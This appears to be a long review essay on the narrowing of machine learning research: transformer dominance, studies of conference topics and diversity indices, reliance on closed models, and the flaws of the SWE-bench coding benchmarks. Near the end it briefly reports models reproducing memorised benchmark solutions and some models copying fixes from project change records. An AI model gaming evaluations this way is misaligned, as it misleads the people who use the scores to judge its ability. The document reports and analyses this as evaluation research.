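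So rewarding gains can produce a monoculture even if everyone knows that the community would do better with a few people elsewhere. The example also suggests that a small change might fix this, since the first two people to leave raise the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.72, which is most of the possible improvement. The reward for a new architecture is also large. In 2024, NVIDIA put the transformer paper's citations at more than 100,000. As one would expect, a reward of that size has attracted some people to the alternatives.

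The model's weakness is that it fixes the two methods' chances in advance. If staying with a default gets easier every time, as Fishman and Hancox-Li argue, then B's chances get worse relative to A's with every year that nobody works on B. Researchers also don't know the chances beforehand. In 2010, most would have identified neural networks as B.

### Is convergence a mistake?

Fishman and Hancox-Li ask whether the reasons for wanting unity in physics or biology apply to machine learning, and mostly think they don't. Physicists can explain several gas laws with one theory because all gases consist of moving molecules. The success of one architecture on both sentences and photographs may not point to a common cause, since a large network could in effect be many separate models joined together. They also don't accept that transformers resemble the brain. Neuroskeptic (2026), in *Why Neuroscientists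 Should Take Transformers Seriously*, disagrees, arguing in part that no other computational model handles language and reasoning as well, but that is only a reason to investigate the resemblance.

They do acknowledge one clear benefit, that a vision researcher can now read a language paper and borrow from it. They also describe several risks. Engineers with a general-purpose model may stop consulting people who know the subject. Scientists in other fields also lose a way of checking results. A biologist who gets the same answer from two unrelated methods has good reason to trust it, but agreement between two transformers is a weaker check. This worry seems overstated for now, because the older statistical methods are still free to download. It would matter more if nobody kept improving them.

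Dotan and Milli (2020) raise a more basic objection in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, arguing that the rise of a type of model changes how people judge models. Some methods do better with little data and others with a lot, so the winner depends on how much data the test provides. Deep learning had won four computer vision contests in 2011 and 2012 before the famous ImageNet result, with little effect on the field. ImageNet had about 1.5 million images in 2010, compared with 19,737 in the older PASCAL VOC contest. In Dotan and Milli's view, researchers who treated ImageNet as decisive also accepted that methods should be compared where data and computing power are plentiful. That favours large companies, uses more energy and encourages the collection of personal data.

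The vision transformer fits their argument well, although they wrote before it appeared. When the Google team trained it on ImageNet alone, it did slightly worse than convolutional networks of similar size. It overtook them after training on much larger collections of up to 300 million images. The largest collection was private to Google, so a university group could have run the ImageNet comparison but not the one with 300 million images.

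Still, a standard isn't bad just because it involves values. People who want a good translator will use one trained on as much text as possible, so a test with plentiful data is the relevant one for them. The stronger complaint is that the published scores left out how much data and computing the models used, so most readers never saw that there was a choice.

The best-known argument for convergence is "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that over 70 years, general methods that use growing computing power have beaten methods with built-in human knowledge by a large margin, in areas such as chess, Go and the DARPA speech contests. He wrote that building in knowledge helps at first but later holds the system back. If he is right, the field lost little when specialised methods for language and vision fell out of use.

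Sutton's essay argues well against hand-written grammars, but it doesn't give a good reason to stop at the transformer, because Mamba is just as general. Hooker's point also applies, because how efficiently a computation runs depends on which chips people have built. In a September 2025 interview, Sutton called large language models a dead end because they learn from what people have written and not from their own experience.

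In the 2023 interviews, Zachary Lipton suggested that the architecture may matter less than people think. He doubted that the transformer was essential and thought that a similar push behind something like an older recurrent network might have achieved similar feats. If so, convergence on the transformer would be arbitrary but fairly harmless, and the narrowing of training data and methods would matter more.

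### Researchers who changed course and researchers who did not

If a field punishes researchers who stay with unfashionable work, their careers should suffer. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) follows 5,359 researchers who published at NeurIPS or the International Conference on Machine Learning between 2003 and 2012. It tracks them to 2022 and treats 2013 as the first year of the deep learning era, so it covers the shift to deep learning and not the later one to transformers.

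The study used a language model to score each researcher's persistence in each year, meaning how similar their new papers were to their earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. It then compared persistence with the number of papers the researcher published at the two conferences and with how those papers ranked by citations among others from the same conference and year. It compared different years of the same person's career, adjusting for co-authors and earlier performance.

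Persistence was associated with more papers throughout. After 2013, ten extra points of persistence were associated with about 0.28 more papers a year, but also with a drop of about 1.8 percentile points in citation rank. This citation penalty did not exist before 2013, stayed close to zero until 2015, and grew over the following years. Researchers who had already published a lot, and those in long-standing teams, changed the least.

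The penalty for keeping to familiar work is small. Researchers who did so could go on publishing, with somewhat less attention. When Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of similar researchers, the more persistent ones published about 0.84 more papers a year, and the difference in citations was too small to be reliable. However, the number of people publishing at the two conferences in a given year fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. Those who left tended to be more junior and less productive, and persistent researchers were no more likely to leave than the rest.

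Bao and colleagues found that about a fifth of the citation penalty for persistent researchers could be explained by their topics going out of fashion. They can't say how much of the rest reflects the quality of the work and how much reflects the tastes of reviewers and readers. Their measure of change records how far researchers moved from their own past work but not what they moved to, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean a switch to neural networks.

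The more useful result for understanding monoculture may be that researchers judged on the number of papers do better by staying with their existing line of work, while those judged on citations do better by moving to another. Most researchers chose a course between the two. That allows unfashionable work to survive, though with fewer readers.

A newer study by Lu, Bao and three colleagues covers about 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. It suggests that major breakthroughs draw so much attention to the winning approach that the range of ideas available for the next breakthrough shrinks, according to *Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026).

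### "Absolutely sick" of transformers

Some of the people who made the transformer dominant now want to move on. Jones said in an October 2025 talk that he was "absolutely sick" of transformers, as reported in VentureBeat's *Sakana AI's CTO says he's absolutely sick of transformers*. He argued that researchers hired on enormous salaries feel pressure to prove their worth quickly, and so choose easy improvements over speculative ideas. Sakana AI added in a September 2026 statement that the popular components work so well that people can keep making progress by adjusting them.

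Yann LeCun made a related complaint before leaving Meta in 2025, saying that scaling language models would not lead to human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, whose network won the 2012 ImageNet contest, described 2020 to 2025 as the age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, another of the transformer's inventors, left Google to lead research on architectures at OpenAI, as 字母榜's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026) reported.

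Of these critics, Jones and Sakana AI question the architecture, among other things, while LeCun mainly questions what the models learn to predict. He wants systems that predict an abstract summary of what will happen next instead of the next word. Meta's models of this kind, known as V-JEPA, contain transformers, so a field could take LeCun's advice and still be as dependent on the transformer as before.

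The simplest reply is that the approach still works. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer, finds little hard evidence that gains from scaling will stop soon. In the same article, Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, makes a safety argument that models trained on human writing pick up roughly ordinary human values, while a system that learned only from its own experience might not. Hooker answers in the later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that size is an unreliable guide to performance, since newer small models now outperform much larger old ones. That argument counts against simply adding parameters but not against transformers, because the small models in the examples are transformers too.

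Recent funding also suggests that not everyone is stuck. By the middle of 2026, LeCun's company, AMI Labs, had raised over $1 billion, as had Ineffable Intelligence, where David Silver is pursuing learning by trial and error without human data. World Labs, which builds models of three-dimensional scenes, had raised another $1 billion. Founders raising money have an interest in predicting that the present approach will fail, and companies that run transformers in their data centres have an interest in predicting that it won't. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, estimated a roughly 50 per cent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

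## Large language models at conferences, 2017 to 2026

Since 2023, a growing share of accepted papers has dealt with large language models, which are very large neural networks trained to predict text and then adapted to many tasks. Nearly all of these models are transformers. Estimates of how much they have narrowed research depend partly on how people count the papers. By one count, they appear in about 4 per cent of the papers at a leading conference, and by another, in more than 60 per cent of the papers at several conferences.

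### Counting papers on language models

Rasul Khanbayov and Hasan Kurban, in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted the topics of 80,814 papers published from 2017 to 2025 at ACL, the computer vision conference CVPR, and the three main machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". There were 944 in 2023, about 8 per cent of that year's papers, and 3,720 in 2025, about 19 per cent.

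They assigned the keywords with software:

1. They took each paper's title and its authors' own keywords, or the abstract if the authors had given no keywords.
2. A program called KeyBERT compared possible phrases with the text as a whole and kept the ones closest to it in meaning, avoiding near-repeats.
3. They merged different names for the same thing under one label, using a separate list of labels for each conference.
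4. They counted the papers with each label by conference and year.

This method depends on the words authors choose. ACL authors tend to name a task, such as named entity recognition (finding the names of people and places in a text), while ICML authors tend to name a method. A paper that uses a language model to find names in hospital records might therefore count only as a paper on named entity recognition. The merging was also incomplete, since "large language model" and "large language models" rank first and second among the topics. The ACL data also seem to include other proceedings, although Khanbayov and Kurban say they kept to the main track. The data contain 1,849 papers for 2021, more than twice as many as the main conference accepted that year.

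*Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to identify papers about large language models (LLMs) among 168,331 papers from 77 computer science conferences between 2019 and 2024. The model checked each title and abstract against a description of what should count, because a keyword search could miss relevant papers that did not contain the expected words. By 2024, more than 60 per cent of papers at language conferences such as ACL were about LLMs, compared with about 20 per cent at machine learning conferences and about 10 per cent at computer vision conferences.

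The two studies differ most on ACL. Khanbayov and Kurban apply the label "large language models" to only 447 of 4,547 papers from 2025, or 10 per cent. Xia and colleagues used a much wider definition, which includes BERT, a 2018 Google model that is small by current standards, and found 503 qualifying papers in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. They did not report checking the classifications against human judgement, so it is unclear how many papers Llama misjudged.

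The definition also affects how sudden the change looks. Khanbayov and Kurban's count rose at least tenfold between 2022 and 2025, a rise they compare to a phase transition. Xia and colleagues' count rose about 3.5-fold, from 2,027 in 2022 to 7,109 in 2024. Some of the tenfold rise probably comes from a change of vocabulary, since a researcher who wrote "BERT" in 2021 might write "large language model" for similar work in 2024.

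Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* counts the exact keywords that authors entered. PIRA's blog post *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* counts papers in loose categories, and one paper can belong to several.

| Count | Papers covered | What qualifies | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paper Copilot | NeurIPS 2025 | Authors typed "Large Language Models" | 3.8% |
| Khanbayov and Kurban | Five conferences, 2025 | The label "large language models" | 6.5% |
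| Khanbayov and Kurban | Five conferences, 2025 | Any keyword containing "language model" | 18.8% |
| Xia and colleagues | Machine learning conferences, 2024 | Llama's judgement of title and abstract | About 20% |
| PIRA | ICLR 2026 posters | Any sign of language or foundation models | 41.8% |
| Xia and colleagues | Language conferences, 2024 | Llama's judgement of title and abstract | Over 60% |

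Foundation models are large models of any kind that people adapt to many tasks. The two figures near 20 per cent are similar only by coincidence, because one includes ACL and CVPR and the other does not.

The exact keyword is a reasonable guide to how many people study language models for their own sake, while the broad definitions are better for estimating how many would have to change their plans if the models disappeared. A high share can still cover different questions. PIRA found that 47 per cent of the language-model posters at ICLR 2026 dealt with efficiency, 44.5 per cent with evaluation and 18.4 per cent with what happens inside the models, with some posters again counted in more than one group.

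### Share and volume

Khanbayov and Kurban see the clearest consolidation at ACL, where the five most common topics took a larger share of the papers every year. Paper counts levelled off or fell for several older tasks, including coreference resolution (working out whom "she" refers to) and word sense disambiguation (working out which kind of "bank" a writer means). Papers on neural machine translation peaked at 64 in 2019 and have been flat since 2022, while those labelled "large language models" rose from 5 to 447 in three years.

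Some of the decline in coreference papers may reflect less need for them. Researchers often studied coreference as a step towards a larger system, such as one that answers questions about a document. A language model that answers the questions directly doesn't need a separate program to resolve pronouns. The counts are equally consistent with researchers following a fashion and leaving the work unfinished.

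Khanbayov and Kurban present NeurIPS as a counterexample. By 2025 language models had overtaken reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) as its largest topic, but optimisation, generalisation and graph neural networks, which process data about connections, still had many papers. Their share fell because the conference grew from 679 papers in 2017 to 5,286 in 2025.

An invented conference shows how an index of diversity treats this situation. It has four topics and grows from 1,000 papers to 4,000:

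| Topic | Papers before | Share before | Papers after | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language models | 100 | 10% | 2,200 | 55% |
| Translation | 300 | 30% | 600 | 15% |
| Object recognition | 300 | 30% | 600 | 15% |
| Robotics | 300 | 30% | 600 | 15% |

A common index squares each topic's share and adds up the squares. The result is higher when papers are more concentrated, and dividing 1 by it gives the effective number of topics, meaning the number of equally popular topics that would be just as concentrated. With s for a topic's share:

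$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

Before the growth, the squared topic shares add up to 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.28, so N is 3.6. Afterwards they add up to 0.3025 + 0.0225 + 0.0225 + 0.0225 = 0.37, so N is 2.7. By this index the conference has lost a quarter of its diversity, although it publishes twice as many translation papers as before and no topic has fewer papers.

Both descriptions are accurate. A new student who picks a topic in proportion to the number of papers on it is half as likely to choose translation. But a translation researcher has twice as many papers to draw on, so the fall in N is not evidence that the subject is dying.

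Paper counts can also hide changes in what a topic covers. Reinforcement learning papers at the five conferences rose from about 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, and their share of all papers barely changed, from 5.6 to 6.1 per cent, but much of their content moved towards language models. *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tracks papers popular on the Hugging Face site, found that by early 2025 about 65 per cent of the reinforcement learning papers in its collection mentioned GRPO, a training method that researchers had taken up to make language models reason. The collection favours fashionable work, so the proportion at conferences was probably lower.

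Researchers can also change conferences without changing topics. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) found that active language researchers published about 80 per cent of their papers at ACL and its sister conferences until 2020, but 63 per cent in 2025. Over the same period, the share at general machine learning conferences rose from about 4 to 31 per cent. If translation researchers were among those who moved, ACL's count of translation papers would fall even if they kept studying translation. This is unlikely to fully explain the fall, because Xue and colleagues pooled 22 conferences of both kinds and still found translation flat or declining.

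### Diversity across the whole field

People were complaining that AI research was narrowing before ChatGPT was released. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) tested the idea on papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, the site where researchers share work before peer review. They selected the AI papers by category and vocabulary, then identified topics with an algorithm that groups words that tend to occur together. About 560 topics remained after they dropped generic ones such as "found initial investigated".

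They measured thematic diversity, the variety of those topics, in three ways.

**Balance** is how evenly papers are spread over topics. One version adds up squared shares, as in the invented conference.

**Rao-Stirling diversity** also takes account of how different the topics are. With d for the distance between two topics, which is large if they rarely appear in the same paper, it is:

$$D = \sum_{i \neq j} d_{ij}\, s_i\, s_j$$

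Suppose a field splits its papers equally between translation and summarisation, with a distance of 0.2. D counts the pair in both orders, so it is 2 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the split is between translation and robot control, with a distance of 0.9, D is 0.45, although balance is the same.

Weitzman diversity adds up the distances between topics without counting how many papers each has, so one paper on robot control raises a field's score as much as a thousand would.

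Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and leveled off in about 2017. Weitzman diversity rose earlier and more smoothly. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different topic algorithm, a different way of finding AI papers, and samples of 1,000 papers from each year. They mostly found the same rise and plateau, with a decline in some versions.

They conclude that the results are broadly consistent with a narrowing of the field. That seems a little strong, since diversity rose steeply and then levelled off, leaving the field more diverse than it was in 2012. They also concede that measures based on shares may understate the range of ideas in a growing field, which is the problem with the invented conference. Topics also don't show which languages the papers tested. Nearly 70 per cent of the papers given as talks at ACL 2021 tested only English.

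They compared companies and universities by drawing repeated samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015, some from papers with company authors and some from papers without. At first sight the result is clearer, because the company samples were less diverse on every measure. Companies published relatively more on language, vision, advertising and computer hardware, and relatively less on health, law and ethics.

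The gap between companies and other organisations is much less certain when individual organisations are compared. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them, allowing for how many papers each had published. In 13 of their 18 versions of the model, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Some of the best-known American universities, including MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft. Those universities also work closely with companies. Klinger and colleagues suspect that companies steer the field, since papers with company authors received about twice as many citations on average (26.5 against 13.6), but they say that their data can't establish cause.

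Later measurements disagree about when any narrowing happened and whether it continues. In *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026) sorted 494,311 papers from AI journals and conferences between 1990 and 2021 into 150 topics. The Gini coefficient across topics fell until about 2012 and then rose, so in their data concentration began rising in the same years that Klinger and colleagues saw diversity growing.

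The difference may come from who published where. About 94 per cent of the AI papers in the preprint collection date from after 2012, when many researchers were only starting to use the site. Each new community would bring its own topics and make the collection more diverse, even if the field itself was no more diverse. Sampling the same number of papers from each year doesn't remove this effect. Zhou and colleagues used established journals and conferences, so the effect should be smaller in their data.

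Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, compared the full texts of papers directly instead of using topics. For each year from 2015 to 2025, they calculated a distance between pairs of papers that is 0 if both use the same words in the same proportions and 1 if they share no words. The average distance stayed flat in physics and mathematics but fell almost linearly in computer science. The fall began well before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021, so it is hard to explain by researchers using language models to write. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute it to the field's growing focus on deep learning and then generative AI.

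Papers can also become more alike in form. In medicine and biology, most of a similar fall in the average distance between papers disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed stock phrases about licences and authors' contributions. They describe no such correction for computer science, where the share of papers with the same five standard sections in the same order rose from 25 to 55 per cent. Format is unlikely to explain the whole fall there, because they also examined the most common technical terms before concluding that topics were converging. But the result covers computer science as a whole, so the average distance could have fallen because machine learning became a larger part of the field, without any narrowing inside machine learning.

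Du and colleagues deny most plainly that research is narrowing, writing that the frontier is "broadening, not converging". They used a language model to assign topics to 13,388 papers that Hugging Face users had picked out between May 2023 and April 2026. New topics kept appearing, up to 408 in a month. The entropy of the topics, the measure of evenness that Joshi and colleagues applied to languages, stayed near 7.9 bits, which is the entropy of about 240 equally common topics.

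This evidence is weaker than the claim. The papers are 2 to 3 per cent of those on arXiv, and users chose them because they liked them. The model labelled topics in free text, so "VLMs" and "Vision-Language Models" counted as separate topics, which raises the entropy and keeps adding new topic names. When Du and colleagues merged such variants, the five largest topics covered 56 per cent of the papers. Flat entropy would also mean only that variety held steady, not that it grew. The monthly number of papers had more than tripled, and larger samples tend to include more rare topics, so the papers might even have become more concentrated while entropy stayed flat.

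Still, their data show no sign of a collapse into one subject. The number of papers on language models kept growing, but their share of the total fell as reinforcement learning and agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) grew faster.

Bao and colleagues used a program to map 579,973 machine learning papers from 2003 to 2022, placing papers with similar content close together. NeurIPS and ICML moved towards ICLR, the conference most associated with deep learning, while the rest of machine learning drifted away from all three. A study limited to leading conferences could therefore find convergence while the wider field was spreading out. However, they compared the centres of these groups, and a conference's centre can move without its range of papers becoming narrower.

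In *More of the same?* (2026), researchers looked for passages that closely resembled text in papers from the previous five years. Among arXiv papers filed under all three of AI, machine learning and language, the average share of similar text rose from about 0.12 per cent in 2015–2020 to about 0.34 per cent in 2025, which is still only about one word in 300. The researchers treat this comparison as a rough check, because the number of earlier papers available to match also grew a great deal.

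### From an architecture to a product

Research topics may still be varied, but the models that researchers use are less varied. The transformer is a published design, and anyone with enough data and computing power can build one. When the transformer was the only default, a student could download a small one such as DistilBERT, keep the file, and rerun the experiment ten years later. Many researchers now use a closed model, which runs on its maker's computers and is available only through the maker's service.

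Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, measured this change in 74,029 papers published since 2018 in the ACL's online archive. They had a language model read each paper in full except for its references and list every model the researchers had used. A hand check of 425 listed models found 94.6 per cent correct, and a second language model gave almost the same lists. Using the full text is better than relying on titles and keywords because it covers papers that use a language model to study something else.

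Of the papers published since the start of 2023, 47.8 per cent used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. OpenAI's models appeared in 95 per cent of all the papers that used such a model. More than half of the papers since 2023 (53.6 per cent) used an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and here the use was spread more widely:

| Maker of closed models | Papers | Maker of open-weight models | Papers |
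| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 19,619 | Meta | 15,126 |
| Google | 4,793 | Alibaba | 8,788 |
| Anthropic | 3,383 | Mistral AI | 5,359 |
| All others together | 1,716 | Google | 4,372 |
| | | DeepSeek | 3,815 |

(A paper that uses several models counts in several rows.)

Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters accounted for 44 per cent of the mentions of open-weight models where the size was known. They are popular partly because they run on a single graphics card. A technique that works at that size may not work on a model many times larger.

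A closed model is deprecated when its maker announces that it will be withdrawn, and shut down when nobody can use it any more. Of the papers that used closed models from the three companies, 71.6 per cent used at least one version that had been deprecated by June 2026, and 34.3 per cent used at least one that had been shut down. Experiments on the shut-down versions can't be rerun as published, at least through any official service.

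The 71.6 per cent includes every paper that tested at least one deprecated model, even if its other models still run. In 1,348 papers, or about 7 per cent, all the closed models had been shut down. Researchers gave the exact version in only 14 per cent of mentions, so Dong and colleagues used the retirement date of the whole product line for names such as "GPT-4". Nearly a third of mentions were too vague to date, so they regard their totals as lower bounds.

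Researchers may be unable to check a published result once the model behind it has been withdrawn. If a paper reports that a way of wording questions improves answers, others can test the idea on newer models, but if they get a different result, they can't tell whether the original paper was wrong or the models differ. Dong and colleagues cite a reproduction attempt in which none of 85 studies that relied on OpenAI's models could be fully reproduced, partly because versions had been withdrawn. Makers can also change a model without announcing it, so a model with the same name may behave differently a few months later.

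Dong and colleagues argue that much supposedly general knowledge about language models is specific to one company's products. They point to how OpenAI's models split text into pieces, and to the models' cultural leanings and safety filters. If these quirks affect thousands of papers, those papers share the resulting errors. One company's decision about prices or access can also affect much of the field at once. Governments can suspend access too, as the United States did with Anthropic's Fable model in 2026.

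At the three main language conferences, 57 to 63 per cent of recent papers used a closed model and 69 to 72 per cent used an open-weight one, so at least a quarter used both. Papers that used open-weight models used a median of three. The 95 per cent figure therefore doesn't show that researchers test only OpenAI's models. Dong and colleagues didn't record what each model was used for, and a paper that uses GPT-4 to label some training data depends on it much less than one that sets out to explain how GPT-4 behaves.

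Closed models have also brought more institutions into the research. Dong and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient for how unevenly institutions used each type of model. The coefficient for closed models fell from 0.98 in 2021 to about 0.82 in 2026, close to the 0.81 for BERT and its relatives. For open-weight models with more than 70 billion parameters, it was still 0.90. A small university can test a very large closed model through a paid service more easily than it can run a very large open one on its own hardware. Replacing closed models with open ones would make experiments easier to repeat, but it could exclude some of those universities from work on the largest models.

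Dong and colleagues want authors to report the exact model version they used, how they accessed it, whether it is still available and what readers could use instead once it is retired. They also want reviewers who ask for tests on a larger or paid model to show that the paper's claim can't be judged without those tests. Such requests can make a product compulsory, as some reviewers did with BLEU in translation. Dong and colleagues did not count how common these requests are.

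## SWE-bench and research on coding agents

Results on a closed model become hard to check once its maker withdraws it, and benchmark results can become uninformative almost as fast. The clearest case is research on coding agents, which are language models with tools for reading files, editing code and running programs over many steps. Their standard test, SWE-bench, appeared in October 2023, and by 2025 companies routinely quoted scores on it when releasing models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a successor benchmark, and in July it withdrew that recommendation.

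### One task, from bug report to verdict

Earlier coding benchmarks mostly asked for short, self-contained programs. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) designed *SWE-bench* to test models on a more typical job, changing a large existing program. They collected about 90,000 proposed changes to 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, report problems and propose fixes. They kept a change only if the project's maintainers had accepted it, it resolved a reported issue, and it came with at least one test that failed on the old code and passed on the new. That left 2,294 tasks. The average project had 438,000 lines of code, and the average human fix added or removed 33 lines.

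One task concerns Sphinx, a program that formats the documentation of other software:

1. A user reports that Sphinx formats the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting is on.
2. The model receives the report and Sphinx's code from before the fix, but not the tests. In this run Jimenez and colleagues made the job easier by supplying only the files that the human fix had changed.
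3. The model, SWE-Llama, finds the right function and writes a patch, a list of lines to add and remove.
4. The scoring program applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. One set checks that the problem has gone, and the other checks that everything else still works.
5. SWE-Llama's patch treats the setting as if it were always on. One test compares the output with the setting off, and it fails, so the task counts as unresolved.

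A patch that fails one test earns as little as no patch at all. The headline metric is the pass rate:

$$\text{Pass rate} = \frac{\text{tasks in which every required test passes}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

Claude 2, the best of the models Jimenez and colleagues first tested, resolved 45 of the tasks, or 1.96 per cent. They acknowledged that all the tasks were in Python, and that passing tests was not enough, because models' code was often less thorough, efficient or readable than people's.

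### The 500 tasks that became the headline

Some SWE-bench tasks were close to impossible. In one, a user asks why scikit-learn ignores an option called "copy". The hidden test passes only if the code gives a warning in the exact words the maintainers chose in a later discussion, which the model isn't shown.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company worked with the SWE-bench team to remove faulty tasks from the benchmark. They hired 93 developers to check 1,699 tasks, with three people on each. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three found a serious fault, which removed 68.3 per cent of them, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 16 per cent on the original set and 33.2 per cent on the new one. The new set had fewer long tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the original scores understated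 the models' ability.

The team also packaged the tasks so that they ran more reliably on different computers, which made the new set easy to adopt. Four months later, *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024), a paper on training small models to fix bugs, used Verified for all its bug-fixing experiments. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, called SWE-bench one of the benchmarks that laboratories "love to list" in their releases. Nobody seems to have counted the papers that relied on Verified alone, so its influence on research is hard to compare with BLEU's.

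The standard experiment for coding agents closely resembled the one in language research, with Python in place of English and the pass rate in place of accuracy. The range of material was arguably narrower. By Willison's count, 850 of the original 2,294 tasks came from the web toolkit Django and 386 from the algebra program SymPy, together more than half. The SWE-bench team did state from the start that its tasks were in Python, whereas many papers on English do not name the language they study.

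Scores were not always comparable. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 tasks, GPT-4 scored from 2.7 to 28.3 per cent, depending on the software that fed it files and ran its commands. The SWE-bench site now has a view that compares models run inside the same simple agent.

### Other languages, long jobs and maintainers

The SWE-bench team built tests for what Verified omitted, but kept Verified as the default view on its site. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks from 42 projects in nine programming languages, and SWE-bench Multimodal has 480 tasks whose issue reports include images. When the team introduced the multilingual set in 2025, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 43 per cent of it, against 63 per cent of Verified. The gap may reflect harder projects rather than unfamiliar languages. One agent's results also can't show whether a technique that helps in Python fails in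 other languages, which is the more damaging possibility for a field with a single default benchmark.

SWE-bench Verified has few long tasks. OpenAI's developers estimated that 196 of its 500 tasks would take a programmer less than 15 minutes, and only 45 more than an hour. MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, has much larger tasks, in which an agent must rebuild an entire existing program. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt one in 14 hours at a cost of $251. The original programs are public, so a model may have seen them in training, but Epoch AI found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on some they had memorized. If every attempt cost $251, comparing ten models on ten programs would cost about $25,000, which is a good reason for most researchers to stay with short tasks.

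In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR tested whether maintainers would accept the patches that SWE-bench Verified counts as correct. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches for 95 tasks, written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Most of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and METR told them to overlook missing tests.

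Maintainers do not judge patches consistently, so METR also gave them 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68 per cent of those. METR divided each model's approval rate by 68 per cent, so 34 per cent approval would become 50 per cent. Even after this adjustment, the test pass rate was on average 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' approval rate, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem.

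The pass rate also hid differences in code quality. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 61 and 60 tasks, but METR found GPT-5's code substantially weaker than the Anthropic models'. METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work, because they had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after criticism. It found only weak evidence that approval was rising more slowly than the pass rate. The study helps explain METR's earlier finding that open-source developers worked more slowly with AI in early 2025, when the best models could already resolve 40 to 52 per cent of Verified.

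### How Verified lost its standing

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for dropping the benchmark. The first was that its tests still rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the tasks. One task asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, but its tests load a helper function called "get_annotation". The task description never mentions that name, so a working fix that uses any other name fails.

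That percentage covers only tasks that a strong model struggled with, and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the full 500. If nobody could solve those tasks fairly, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent. The leading score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, so much of the apparent slowdown may have come from flaws in the test. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the tasks were faulty. Its page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed".

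The second reason was contamination, meaning that the models' training data had included the tasks or their solutions. OpenAI had warned in 2024 that this was likely, because the projects are public. In 2026 it used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three reproduced details of some tasks that could only have come from training. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix when given only the task's ID. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option that the report did not spell out, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had introduced it. Contamination therefore helps most on unfair tasks, where a model without prior knowledge would have to guess. OpenAI did not estimate how much contamination raised scores.

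Jimenez and colleagues had planned for contamination. Their method could gather new tasks automatically, including ones written after a model's training had ended. But 93 developers can't recheck a benchmark every few months, and scores on a changing set are hard to compare. The field settled on a fixed, hand-checked list, which was more reliable but no longer protected against contamination.

### SWE-bench Pro and FrontierCode

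OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, as the successor to Verified. It had found fewer signs of contamination in Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. Other groups used Pro in much the same way as Verified. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, charts progress on the benchmark since GPT-4o. The top score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

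OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a second audit, in which an automated review with human supervision judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* (2026), an independent audit of the whole set, found that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks were unsolvable as posed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

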